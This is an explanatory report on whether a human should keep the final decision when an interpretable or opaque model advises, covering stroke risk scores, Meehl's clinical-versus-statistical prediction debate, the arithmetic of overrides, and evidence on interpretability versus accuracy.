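# Whether a human should keep the final decision when an interpretable model advises

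## The division of roles and the two questions it raises

A decision-support model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a case to make a prediction or recommendation, and leaves the choice to a person. Public institutions use many of these models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk scores when deciding whether to release people before trial. It also describes tools that warn hospital staff of sepsis or match jobseekers to training programmes. In each case, the model's output is separate from the final decision, which is the choice that takes effect. Institutions usually leave the final decision to a human, hoping that this makes decisions more accurate, better trusted and easier to hold someone accountable for. Some people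 go further and treat the human's presence as a justification for using models that nobody can inspect.

### A score that a clinician can check by hand

Atrial fibrillation, the most common lasting disorder of heart rhythm, raises the risk of stroke about fivefold in untreated patients. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but can cause bleeding, so a clinician has to decide who should take them. The 2024 European guideline offers a points score, CHA2DS2-VA, for that decision. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024) lists one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an age of 75 or more and for an earlier stroke or similar clot. The guideline advises treatment for a score of two or more. It advises considering treatment for a score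 of one and, because of the bleeding risk, advises against it for a score of zero, as the Norwegian study *Timing of stroke risk reassessment in atrial fibrillation patients* notes.

A woman of 70 with high blood pressure and nothing else on the list has two points, so the advice is to treat. She and her clinician can each do the sum in a few seconds. If it turns out that someone copied the blood pressure entry from another patient's chart, she drops to one point and the advice weakens to "consider".

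The score is an interpretable model because a person can follow its whole calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what researchers mean by interpretability, defines a transparent model in the strictest sense as one whose every step a human could work through in reasonable time. This test concerns a model's size more than its type, so a list of thousands of rules fails it even if each rule is in plain English. People can also easily dispute individual items in a model that passes. The score's previous version, CHA2DS2-VASc, included the patient's sex. The guideline dropped that item on the ground that it made no difference to the treatment decision, so anyone who disagrees knows which claim to dispute.

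The clinician may know relevant facts that are not on the list. Under the guideline, physicians should take account of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, but it earns no points, so a patient with the disease can have a score of zero. Facts that bear on the case and that the human has but the model lacks are the human's private information.

Yu, Azariah and colleagues (2026) built a very different adviser for the same disease. Their paper, *Integration of clinical data with scanned ECGs using deep learning methods*, describes a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of stroke within a year from clinical data and a scan of the patient's paper electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity). The network turns the scan into 512 numbers, none with a medical label, and combines them with the clinical data through further layers of arithmetic.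 Nobody can follow that calculation, so the network is called an opaque model, or black box.

The network also did better than the older points score on patients from Kerala, India, with an area under the curve of 0.816 against 0.666. This measure is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who went on to have a stroke above a random patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The test was small. The team's reported rates imply ten strokes among the 190 patients held back for testing, and the network caught three of them at the chosen threshold. A logistic regression, which used a weighted sum of clinical facts and no ECG image, reached 0.766, closing two thirds of the gap. The review *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia* describes a much larger Korean study in which a deep network had a smaller lead over the older score, 0.727 against 0.651. Some researchers hold that a well-made interpretable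 model need not lose any accuracy. This report assumes for now that the network's lead is real.

The network's makers can still partly explain how it works. Yu and colleagues report that the ECG images supplied 57.1% of its predictive signal. The figure comes from a permutation analysis, in which researchers scramble an input and measure how far performance falls. This is a post hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output produced after the fact. Other kinds include heat maps laid over an image, similar past cases and generated text. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that modellers can get such explanations without giving up predictive performance. However, the explanation may not match how the output arose. The 57.1% figure is also coarse, because a cardiologist learns from it that ECGs mattered across the group, but not what in this patient's trace raised the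 risk.

### Four ways to divide the work

A clinic could combine the points score and the clinician in at least four ways.

1. The model decides. Software prescribes at two points or more and no one looks at the case. Spam filters already work like this.
2. The model advises and the human decides every case. The European guideline assumes this arrangement. When the clinician departs from the recommendation, that is an override.
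3. A rule splits the cases, which researchers call deferral. Software could handle everyone with zero points or with two and more, and send the patients with one point to a clinician.
4. The human supervises. Prescriptions go out by rule while a clinician watches the stream and stops the ones that look wrong.

Advice and supervision are easy to confuse because both give a human the chance to act in every case, but they differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If a model recommends a drug, the patient gets it under supervision unless the clinician intervenes, but under advice only once the clinician approves it.

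The formal division of roles may also differ from what happens in practice. Liu and colleagues recall a large pilot study in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so in practice they decided alone. A clinician who signs whatever the software proposes does the opposite, and the process comes close to full automation. Poor advice can lead people into either habit. One widely used sepsis model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, and staff who get that many alerts may stop reading them. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee good decisions or good outcomes for the person, and Liu and colleagues want evaluators to study all three separately.

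### Performance, reliance and accountability

In a hypothetical example, clinicians alone make the right call in 70 cases out of 100, the model alone in 80, and clinicians with the model in 75. This is augmentation, because the clinicians do better with the model than without it, but it is not synergy, which requires the pair to beat both the clinicians alone and the model alone. A hospital that compares only results before and after introducing the model will report five more correct calls per 100 cases. If it also tests the model alone, it will find that giving clinicians the final decision results in five fewer correct calls than using the model by itself. Much of the disagreement about human oversight arises because writers have different comparisons in mind.

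Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what a person does with the advice. A nurse may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the experiments and argue that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people use advice well. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. A clinician who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time will have an excellent record, but Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because the clinician is merely complying. There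 is less evidence on appropriate reliance than the volume of writing suggests. Their search returned 729 records, and 22 studies with an objective measure of it remained after screening, 20 of which tested novices.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that whether to hand over control depends less on how often a model errs than on which cases it gets wrong. A person loses nothing by handing over control if the model errs only on cases that humans also get wrong, but supervision may always be worth having if the model errs on cases that humans find easy.

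Accountability concerns the person affected by a decision, and it requires someone who can give reasons for the decision, correct it, and answer for it. In the article's example of a refused loan, an applicant who learns the reason can contest a false premise and perhaps overturn the refusal. The patient with the wrong blood pressure entry is in the same position. But someone may be able to do some of these things and not others. A clinician who prescribes on the network's advice can withdraw the prescription and can answer for it, in the sense that the patient can complain about a named individual, but the clinician cannot explain why the network put the risk where it did. A doctor's explanation of their own decision can also be post hoc, because people may decide by one process and explain themselves by another.

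### Two questions, and why one answer is not enough

The first question is whether the clinician should keep the final decision. Answering it requires comparing a clinician who can override the points score with other arrangements that use the same score, including one in which the score alone determines the decision. The second question is whether the clinician's having the final decision justifies replacing the points score with the network. This requires comparing a clinician advised by the score with a clinician advised by the network.

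Even if the answer to the first question is yes, the second remains open, because what lets clinicians improve on the points score may not help them with the network. Suppose they improve on the score by catching patients like the one with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and no points. They can do this because they can see that the disease is missing from the score's list. An ECG often shows traces of the disease, so the network's low estimate may already allow for it. Clinicians with the same knowledge of the patient can't tell whether it does, so they risk counting the disease twice if they raise the estimate and not counting it at all if they leave it alone.

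Another invented example shows how this could affect accuracy. Suppose the score is right in 80 cases of 100, and clinicians who use it are right in 84. The network is right in 85, but clinicians who use it are right in only 83, because they cannot tell its good advice from its bad and override it in the wrong cases. The final decisions are then less accurate with the network, even though it is the more accurate model. The opposite result is equally possible in principle, since a network could be so much more accurate than the score that clinicians would do better with it despite overriding it badly. Finding out which result occurs requires measuring the accuracy of the clinician and the model together.

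A person can sometimes check a model's answer without knowing how the model calculated it. If an opaque model marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at the spot. A clinician can't check a predicted one-year risk of stroke this way, so they depend much more on being able to follow the calculation.

A hospital might answer yes to the first question for accountability alone, because it wants a named person responsible for every prescription. But a clinician can sign off on a neural network's output as easily as on an interpretable score. Whether a signature is enough when the signer cannot explain the reasons depends on what accountability is for, and greater accuracy does not settle that.

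### Meehl, Grove and the actuary's last word

The debate over who should make the final decision began before clinics used computers. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast: an expert's informal judgement and a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table of past rates. Meehl separated the question of how the facts are combined from the question of where they come from. A psychiatrist's impression of a patient can go into a formula like any other information. In one early study of electroshock therapy, a scale built largely from such impressions forecast the results far better than the psychiatric staff did.

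Some of the formulas were as simple as CHA2DS2-VA. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 factors that favoured success on parole. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, published 25 years after Meehl's book, presented evidence that even a sum with equal weights predicts a numerical outcome better than clinical intuition does.

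Experts have usually failed to predict more accurately than a formula, even when they had information it lacked. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students from test scores, questionnaires, a personality inventory and an interview. An equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors were about as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men. Meehl had about 20 such studies in 1954, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did as well or better in every one. The article also summarises a meta-analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000, covering 136 studies in medicine, psychology, education and criminal justice. The formula was clearly more accurate in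 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human was clearly more accurate in eight. A clear difference was a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. The humans had more information than the formula in a majority of the studies, and the eight studies in which they did better had no obvious feature in common.

This is strong evidence about how experts and formulas compare as rivals. It bears less directly on advice, since the meta-analysis could include studies in which no clinician saw the formula's answer before deciding. Many clinicians objected at the time that they used both methods and that the contest was artificial. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of Jones, an applicant to dental school. The equation predicts that Jones will do well, the dean's committee predicts that Jones will do poorly, and the school cannot both admit and reject Jones. When the two methods disagree,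 the decision can follow only one of them. Meehl's book ends on that point, with the words "always the actuary will have the final word."

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the terms of the comparison favored the statistical method from the start. Suppose a group of people have identical recorded data, and the event happens to a share *q* of them. A forecaster who has only those data must give everyone in the group the same probability *p*. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the group's average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore a rate, which is what actuaries calculate. Once everyone agrees to judge by averages, over a few possible outcomes and a fixed set of data, the statistical method wins almost by definition. Recht objects that the person in front of the judge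 or doctor cares about one case, not the average. That seems right as a point about what else people are owed in a decision, but it does not make the clinician more accurate. The proof still leaves two gaps. A real table uses past rates, which become less accurate as populations change, and a human who knows something outside the recorded data need not give everyone in the group the same probability.

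Meehl had seen the second gap himself. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday, and then someone learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Anyone would override the equation. Grove and Meehl doubt that many real overrides resemble this one. Clinician and formula score the same where they agree, so if clinicians were right in most of their overrides, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they do not. But Grove and Meehl also admit that the disagreements in those studies are a mixture. Some may be cases like the broken leg, and in many others the clinician may have weighed the same facts badly or inconsistently, so the bad overrides could hide a few good ones. If research confirmed this, they would want clinicians to follow the equation by default and override it only on very clear grounds. In 1996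 they knew of no study that had tested it.

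## When a human override adds accuracy in theory

Grove and Meehl argued that clinicians who were right in most of their overrides would beat the formula. That is a piece of arithmetic, and it holds for any yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model alone is right in a share *a* of cases. The human overrides it in a share *d* of all cases and is right in a share *r* of those overrides. With only two possible answers, either the human or the model must be right whenever they disagree. A correct override therefore repairs an error by the model, and a mistaken override spoils a correct answer. The repairs add *dr* to the model's accuracy and the spoiled answers subtract *d*(1 − *r*), so the accuracy of the final decisions is

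*a* + *dr* − *d*(1 − *r*) = *a* + *d*(2*r* − 1).

Overrides help only if *r* is above one half. The human's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a clinician who is 70% accurate alone can still improve on a model that is 84% accurate if they choose their disagreements well.

Someone who overrode that model at random would be right only 16% of the time, because that is how often the model is wrong. To be right more than half the time, they have to find cases in which the model is more likely to be wrong than right, and a more accurate model leaves fewer of them. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, and correct overrides cannot outnumber the model's errors, so *d* must be less than 2(1 − *a*). If a model is right 95% of the time, anyone who overrides it in more than 10% of cases will lower accuracy, however expert they are.

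### Comparing two advisers

The same formula can compare a human advised by an interpretable model with a human advised by an opaque one. In an invented example, the interpretable model is right in 84% of cases and the opaque model in 87%. Clinicians override each model in 8% of cases, but 70% of their overrides are right with the interpretable model and only 45% with the opaque one.

| Per 1,000 cases | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
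|---|---|---|
| Model alone is right | 840 | 870 |
| Correct overrides | 56 | 36 |
| Mistaken overrides | 24 | 44 |
| Final decision is right | 872 | 862 |

As in the earlier example of the score and the network, the less accurate model leads to more accurate decisions, here 87.2% against 86.2%. But small changes would remove this advantage. Decisions made with the opaque model would be equally accurate if 51.25% of the overrides were right instead of 45%, or if the model's own accuracy were 88%. A hospital that installed the opaque model and forbade overrides would get 870 cases right, only two fewer than clinicians get right with the interpretable model. So anyone who defends the interpretable model on grounds of accuracy has to show that *r* falls a long way when people cannot follow the calculation. Testing the two models on past data measures only *a*. To learn *d* and *r*, researchers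 have to observe people at work, as some have done with judges and child-protection workers.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though few hospitals would. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding on an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, one that finds nothing is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth some amount ε in between. The biopsy is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

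Suppose ε is 0.2. Overriding "no biopsy" is then worthwhile if more than 20% of the patients in such overrides have the disease, while overriding "biopsy" is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the patients are healthy. The threshold, previously one half, now depends on the direction of the override. Suppose all 80 overrides of the opaque model changed "no biopsy" to "biopsy". The 36 correct ones gain 0.8 units each and the 44 mistaken ones lose 0.2 each, for a net gain of 20 units, even though eight fewer decisions are correct. Such gains should be uncommon with a well-built model, because its makers would already have set it to recommend a biopsy at any risk above 20%.

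### Varshney's proof

The formula doesn't explain why *r* should differ between advisers. In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) try to prove that people decide better with interpretable models. They use the theory of distributed detection, which engineers apply to networks of sensors. In their set-up, a model calculates how strongly its evidence favours "yes" over "no" and sends the human a signal with a limited number of levels. The human combines this signal with separate evidence and decides. They define a black box as a model whose signal has two levels, yes and no, and an interpretable model as one whose signal has three or more.

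An invented example shows where the advantage comes from. Half of all patients have a disease, and the model sends a low, medium or high signal with these probabilities:

| Signal | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The clinician's own examination gives the right answer in 70% of patients, sick or healthy, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. After a low signal, the odds are six to one against disease. A positive examination multiplies the odds of disease by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but disease is still less likely than not, so the clinician should go with the model. The same holds in reverse after a high signal. A medium signal leaves the odds even, so the clinician should follow the examination. Low and high signals give 60 correct decisions per 100 patients, and medium signals give 21,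 for an accuracy of 81%.

If low and medium are merged into a single "no", 40% of sick patients and 90% of healthy patients receive that signal, so the odds are 2.25 to one against disease. A positive examination makes disease slightly more likely than not. The clinician should now override every "no" when the examination is positive, which gives an accuracy of 75.5%. The merger lowers the pair's accuracy by five and a half points, although the model alone is right 75% of the time in both versions.

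The override formula shows the same loss. With two levels, the best possible clinician overrides 27.5% of cases and is right in 50.9% of those. With three levels, if medium counts as a "no" from the model, the clinician overrides 15% of cases and is right in 70% of those. The extra level lets the clinician see which "no" answers were close calls.

Varshney and colleagues prove a general version in four steps.

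1. They measure how far the signals of sick and healthy patients overlap. If level *j* has probability *p*ⱼ in one group and *q*ⱼ in the other, the overlap is the sum over all levels of *p*ⱼ^(1−λ) × *q*ⱼ^λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The sum is 1 if both groups produce the same signals equally often and 0 if they share none. The negative logarithm of its smallest value, over all λ, is the Chernoff information, so less overlap means more information.
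2. An inequality shows that splitting a level reduces the overlap. With λ at one half, low and medium contribute √(0.1 × 0.6) + √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.545 when separate and √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6 when merged. The whole sum is 0.790 with three levels and 0.845 with two.
3. The human's evidence is independent of the model's once the true answer is fixed, so it contributes equally in both versions and cannot cancel the difference.
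4. A theorem by the statistician Herman Chernoff links more Chernoff information to a lower probability of error. Varshney and colleagues conclude that a human with a model of three or more levels errs less than a human with a two-level model.

In the third step, Varshney and colleagues add the human's information to the model's, which is exact only if the same λ gives the smallest sum for both. The conclusion still follows, because the inequality in the second step holds at every λ. The fourth step slightly overstates the result. Chernoff's theorem describes how fast errors become rare as the number of independent observations grows, but a clinician has one patient and one signal. An ideal clinician can't do worse with the finer signal, since they could always merge the levels themselves. But they may do no better, for example if their own evidence is too weak to change the answer at any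 level.

### What the proof counts as interpretable

A more serious difficulty is that the proof's definition of interpretability includes an opaque network that reports low, medium or high risk, because its signal has three levels. Varshney and colleagues concede this. They also assume that signals can't have very many levels, since people can only take in so much. The theorem supports telling the human how strong the model's evidence is, which the stroke network tested in Kerala can do by printing its risk estimate. The theorem cannot settle whether interpretability is worth a loss of accuracy, because it assumes that both kinds of model extract the evidence equally well.

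The proof also assumes that the human makes the final decision. In the clinical example, a program that received the result of the examination as one more input would reach the same 81%. As Meehl pointed out long ago, a psychiatrist's impression can go into the formula. Varshney and colleagues note that the less noisy sensor should make the decision in many sensor networks, though not in all of them. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the parallel with people: "You can combine humans and machines, provided the machine has the last word!" The theory gives a reason to use what the human knows. Whether the human or the machine should combine that knowledge with the other evidence depends on whether it can be written down in time and on which of them combines evidence better.

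The clinician in the proof combines it perfectly and never sees the model's evidence. Real clinicians often do, since everything that goes into a stroke score is in the patient's chart. Guo and colleagues, who supplied the biopsy example, prove that this makes a large difference. Their ideal decision-maker knows the true probability of every outcome given every set of facts. An explanation is a function of the model's inputs and its prediction, so it can't contain information that those lack, and an ideal decision-maker who already has both gains nothing from it. One who sees all the inputs gains nothing from the prediction either.

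No clinician is like that. People use models because a model has learned from thousands of outcomes that no clinician has in mind. But the result does show that explanations can help only people who don't infer everything they could from the facts they have. An argument for explanations therefore needs a claim about which of these failures people are prone to and how an explanation corrects them, and Varshney's theorem doesn't contain one.

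### Counting the same evidence twice

One likely failure is double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of independence and perfect combination. It shows that the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing the advice. If the penalty is larger than that value, the human would have done better without the advice.

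Their example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients shows how valuable separate evidence can be. The physician and the model each correctly flag 70% of sick patients and wrongly flag 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, too low to start a risky treatment. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which is high enough to treat.

Suppose instead that both flags come from the same blood test. The second flag then adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5%, but a physician who mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation believes it is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They define overlap as the share of the model's evidence that the human already has, and analyze how ignoring it affects a human's numerical estimate.

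If the human already knows less than half of the model's evidence, advice always improves on the human alone, even when the model is weak. If the human knows more than half, advice from a weak model reduces accuracy. Suppose the human's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge everybody starts with, and the human already knows two thirds of the model's evidence. Under the paper's formulas, the human does best alone if the model's evidence is less than two thirds as precise as their own. The human and model together do best from there up to about 1.1 times as precise, and beyond that the model does best alone. If the human knows 45% of the model's evidence, the pair stays ahead until the model's evidence is about 1.5 times as precise as the human's. At 75% or more, the pair is never best.

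Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people keep using them in the same way, the model alone will eventually be more accurate than a person advised by it. This conclusion depends entirely on people failing to allow for the overlap. A person who did allow for it would always gain from the advice and could always add something to it.

The theory gives reasons for choosing either the stroke score or the ECG network. The score uses facts the clinician already has, so its overlap is nearly complete, and it mainly offers better weights. The network may pick up patterns in the trace that no cardiologist reads, which would lower the overlap and make its advice more informative. But clinicians are more likely to count a fact twice with the network, as with the patient who had cardiomyopathy. Amin and colleagues suggest displays that separate new information from old as one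 way to reduce double counting, and a points list is close to such a display. They did not measure overlap in any real task, so their theory is not yet enough to choose between the two.

### A ceiling on the gain

If neither the human's judgment nor the model's adds much information to the other, even perfect use of the advice will improve accuracy only slightly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate the maximum gain in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The baseline is the score from always following the human or always following the model, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideal chooser who sees the case and both recommendations and picks one. The maximum gain is the difference between the two scores, which in the three-level example is six percentage points, from 75% to 81%.

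The calculation shows that some experiments had almost no room for synergy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so participants had almost nothing to gain by using their own judgement.

Guo and colleagues also split people's shortfall from the ideal chooser into two parts: reliance loss, from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law school admission test, participants relied on the model somewhat too much, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. In terms of the override formula, *d* was roughly right and *r* was too low. Telling participants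 to trust the model less would not have helped much, because they needed to know where it was likely to fail.

This framework also changes what counts as a bad decision. Suppose someone expects a model to be right nine times in ten and follows it over their own hunch, but the model is wrong. By the usual definition they over-relied on it, even though they made the best choice given what they knew. Guo and colleagues judge reliance by the probabilities at the time of the decision, which seems fairer because people must act before they know the outcome.

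A later paper by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, applies the same approach to choosing a model. It measures how much a model's predictions would add for an ideal user who already has the human's decisions. The reverse calculation measures what the human's decisions would add to the model's predictions. In an experiment with online participants, people improved more over their unaided decisions when the model held more information that human decisions lacked. Benchmark accuracy does not measure this added information, because a developer can raise a model's accuracy by improving it on cases that clinicians already get right, and the clinicians will gain almost nothing.

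### Private information makes good advice harder to learn

So far, private information has been the main reason to keep a human in the decision. It also makes the model's job harder. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, study a machine and a human who must learn to work together. In each round the machine sees some facts and sends a recommendation. The human sees the recommendation and some private facts, and acts. Both then learn how well the action turned out, but not how any other action would have turned out. (A "bandit" problem takes its name from slot machines, where the gambler likewise learns only about the lever they pulled.)

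The machine has to find the best of many possible rules for giving advice. If it had access to the human's private information and rule for responding to advice, it could learn about many of them from a single round by working out what the human would have done under each. The performance lost while learning would then grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, either private information or opacity (neither side has access to the other's possible decision rules) makes this impossible. The machine then has to try its rules on people one after another, and the loss grows with the square root of the number of rules. Going from a thousand rules to a million multiplies the first bound by about 1.4 and the worst-case bound by about 32.

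An interpretable model would not remove this difficulty. In the theorem, the human follows a fixed rule, but the machine cannot predict how that human will respond. Even when a clinician can read every line of a points score, its designers cannot predict how the clinician will respond to it. Designers can instead build a few plausible versions of a tool and test each with the people who will use it. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a closely related strategy is nearly the best possible when nothing more is known about the task. Learning becomes much easier if a fixed rule assigns each case to either the human or the machine, since neither then has to predict the other's response. Both results assume perfectly rational players with unlimited computing capacity, so real teams should not expect to learn faster than the results imply.

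Opacity hinders someone who oversees a model as a whole less than someone who uses it case by case. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse a regulator who supervises a lender and can understand only a simple summary of the lender's model. They find that requiring a fully transparent model is worthwhile only if the regulator's and lender's aims differ widely or a simple model predicts almost as well. In their test on credit records, an unregulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A simple transparent model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and predicted considerably worse. When the regulator instead allowed a complex model and checked the variables most tied to group differences, the gap almost vanished.

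That is good evidence against demanding transparency for every purpose. But the regulator knew which fault to look for and could check for it across many thousands of applicants. A clinician deciding whether to override advice about one patient usually has neither advantage.

### Four situations

Liu and colleagues combine these considerations in a scheme based on whether a human must keep control of the final decision and whether the human is likely to have information that differs from what the model learned from.

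| | Similar information | Different information |
|---|---|---|
| **Human need not decide** | Automate the decision | Divide the cases between human and model |
| **Human must decide** | Persuade the human to accept the advice | Show the human where each is likely to do better |

The case for automation in the top left rests on the many comparisons of experts with formulas that Meehl began. If the human knows nothing the model doesn't, there is little reason to expect *r* to exceed one half. When the human and the model have different information and no human has to decide, designers can use a fixed rule, or one learned from data, to send each case to whichever is likely to handle it better.

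Liu and colleagues recommend interpretable models in the bottom left of the scheme, where the human has no extra information but must decide for reasons of liability or accountability. The aim is to get people to accept advice, on what they describe as the typical assumption that people follow advice more readily when they understand where it comes from. Varshney's purpose is very different. If the human has nothing to add, the most accurate policy is never to override, and an interpretable model improves accuracy by bringing *d* close to zero, so that the human decides less. A hospital may still want a responsible person to make the decision, but it should not expect that person to improve accuracy.

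At the bottom right, overrides can add accuracy. Examples are the clinician who knows about a patient's cardiomyopathy and the one who notices that a blood pressure reading came from someone else's chart. Liu and colleagues advise giving such people feedback on past outcomes, so that they learn which kinds of case they tend to get right and which the model does. Explanations may also let them compare the basis for the model's prediction with their own reasoning. A confidence figure alone needs more care, because "90% sure" describes the model's record on the facts it was given, and the human may know a fact that makes this patient an exception.

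Institutions often assume that their staff know something the model doesn't, and they can test this assumption. Liu and colleagues describe a test by Alur and colleagues of whether human predictions still carry information about the outcome after accounting for everything available to the model. A positive result shows that staff have extra information, but not that they use it in the right cases. To run the test, a clinic needs records of what its clinicians predicted before they saw the model's score.

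## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

The case for the stroke network depends on its being more accurate than a model clinicians can check. If it isn't, a clinic that adopts it gives up the checkable model and gets nothing in return. Even if the network is more accurate, that advantage can disappear when people override it in the wrong cases. Many people assume the advantage exists. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* states the common view that larger and more complex models usually perform better and are harder to understand, so a black box will often be more useful on policy questions with many interacting influences.

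Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The claim mainly concerns tabular data in which each column is meaningful on its own, such as age, blood pressure or number of earlier arrests. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees seldom do much better than a logistic regression or a short list of rules.

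### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret and takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, working from data on Broward County, Florida, found a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
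- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

Anyone can apply the list or argue with it. For example, a defence lawyer could reasonably call it arbitrary that a man with two earlier offences counts as a risk at 23 but not at 24. The list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

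COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests a formula people could follow if the company published it. Beating it shows that its secrecy and length added no accuracy, but a modern opaque model might still do better than an interpretable one. For evidence that it wouldn't, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

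### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin attributes such ties to the fact that a finite dataset is not enough to identify one best model. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy up or down by about a point and a half, and a great many models fall within that margin. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin reasons that if the set of nearly-best models is large and its members differ substantially, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

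This is an argument about what is likely, and it guarantees nothing for a particular dataset. It also leaves open how to find the simple model. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It solved the Broward problem in under a minute. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months looking for a good points score by hand, adding, dropping and rounding items.

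A developer can't know in advance which kind of interpretable model to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions. Someone who tries only one small tree and finds it less accurate than a neural network has learned little about how much accuracy interpretable models in general give up.

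### Tabular data in 2026

A large test on heart disease supports Rudin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*). One was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. For each input, an EBM learns a curve that assigns points to every value. It usually also learns tables of points for some pairs of inputs, then adds up all the points. It resembles CHA2DS2-VA, but with many more, and much finer, points.

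The EBM reached an area under the curve of 0.8430, compared with 0.8405 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.8440 for TabICL, the best of the ten models. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions from a new one without further training. It took over 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

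The choice of inputs affected the scores far more than the choice of model. All ten models scored about 0.89 until the team removed two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis: earlier angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. Each model then lost about 0.05, roughly fifty times the gap between TabICL and the EBM. Rudin describes a similar result from a project on New York's electrical grid, where algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the models, correcting the data and starting again brought significant improvements.

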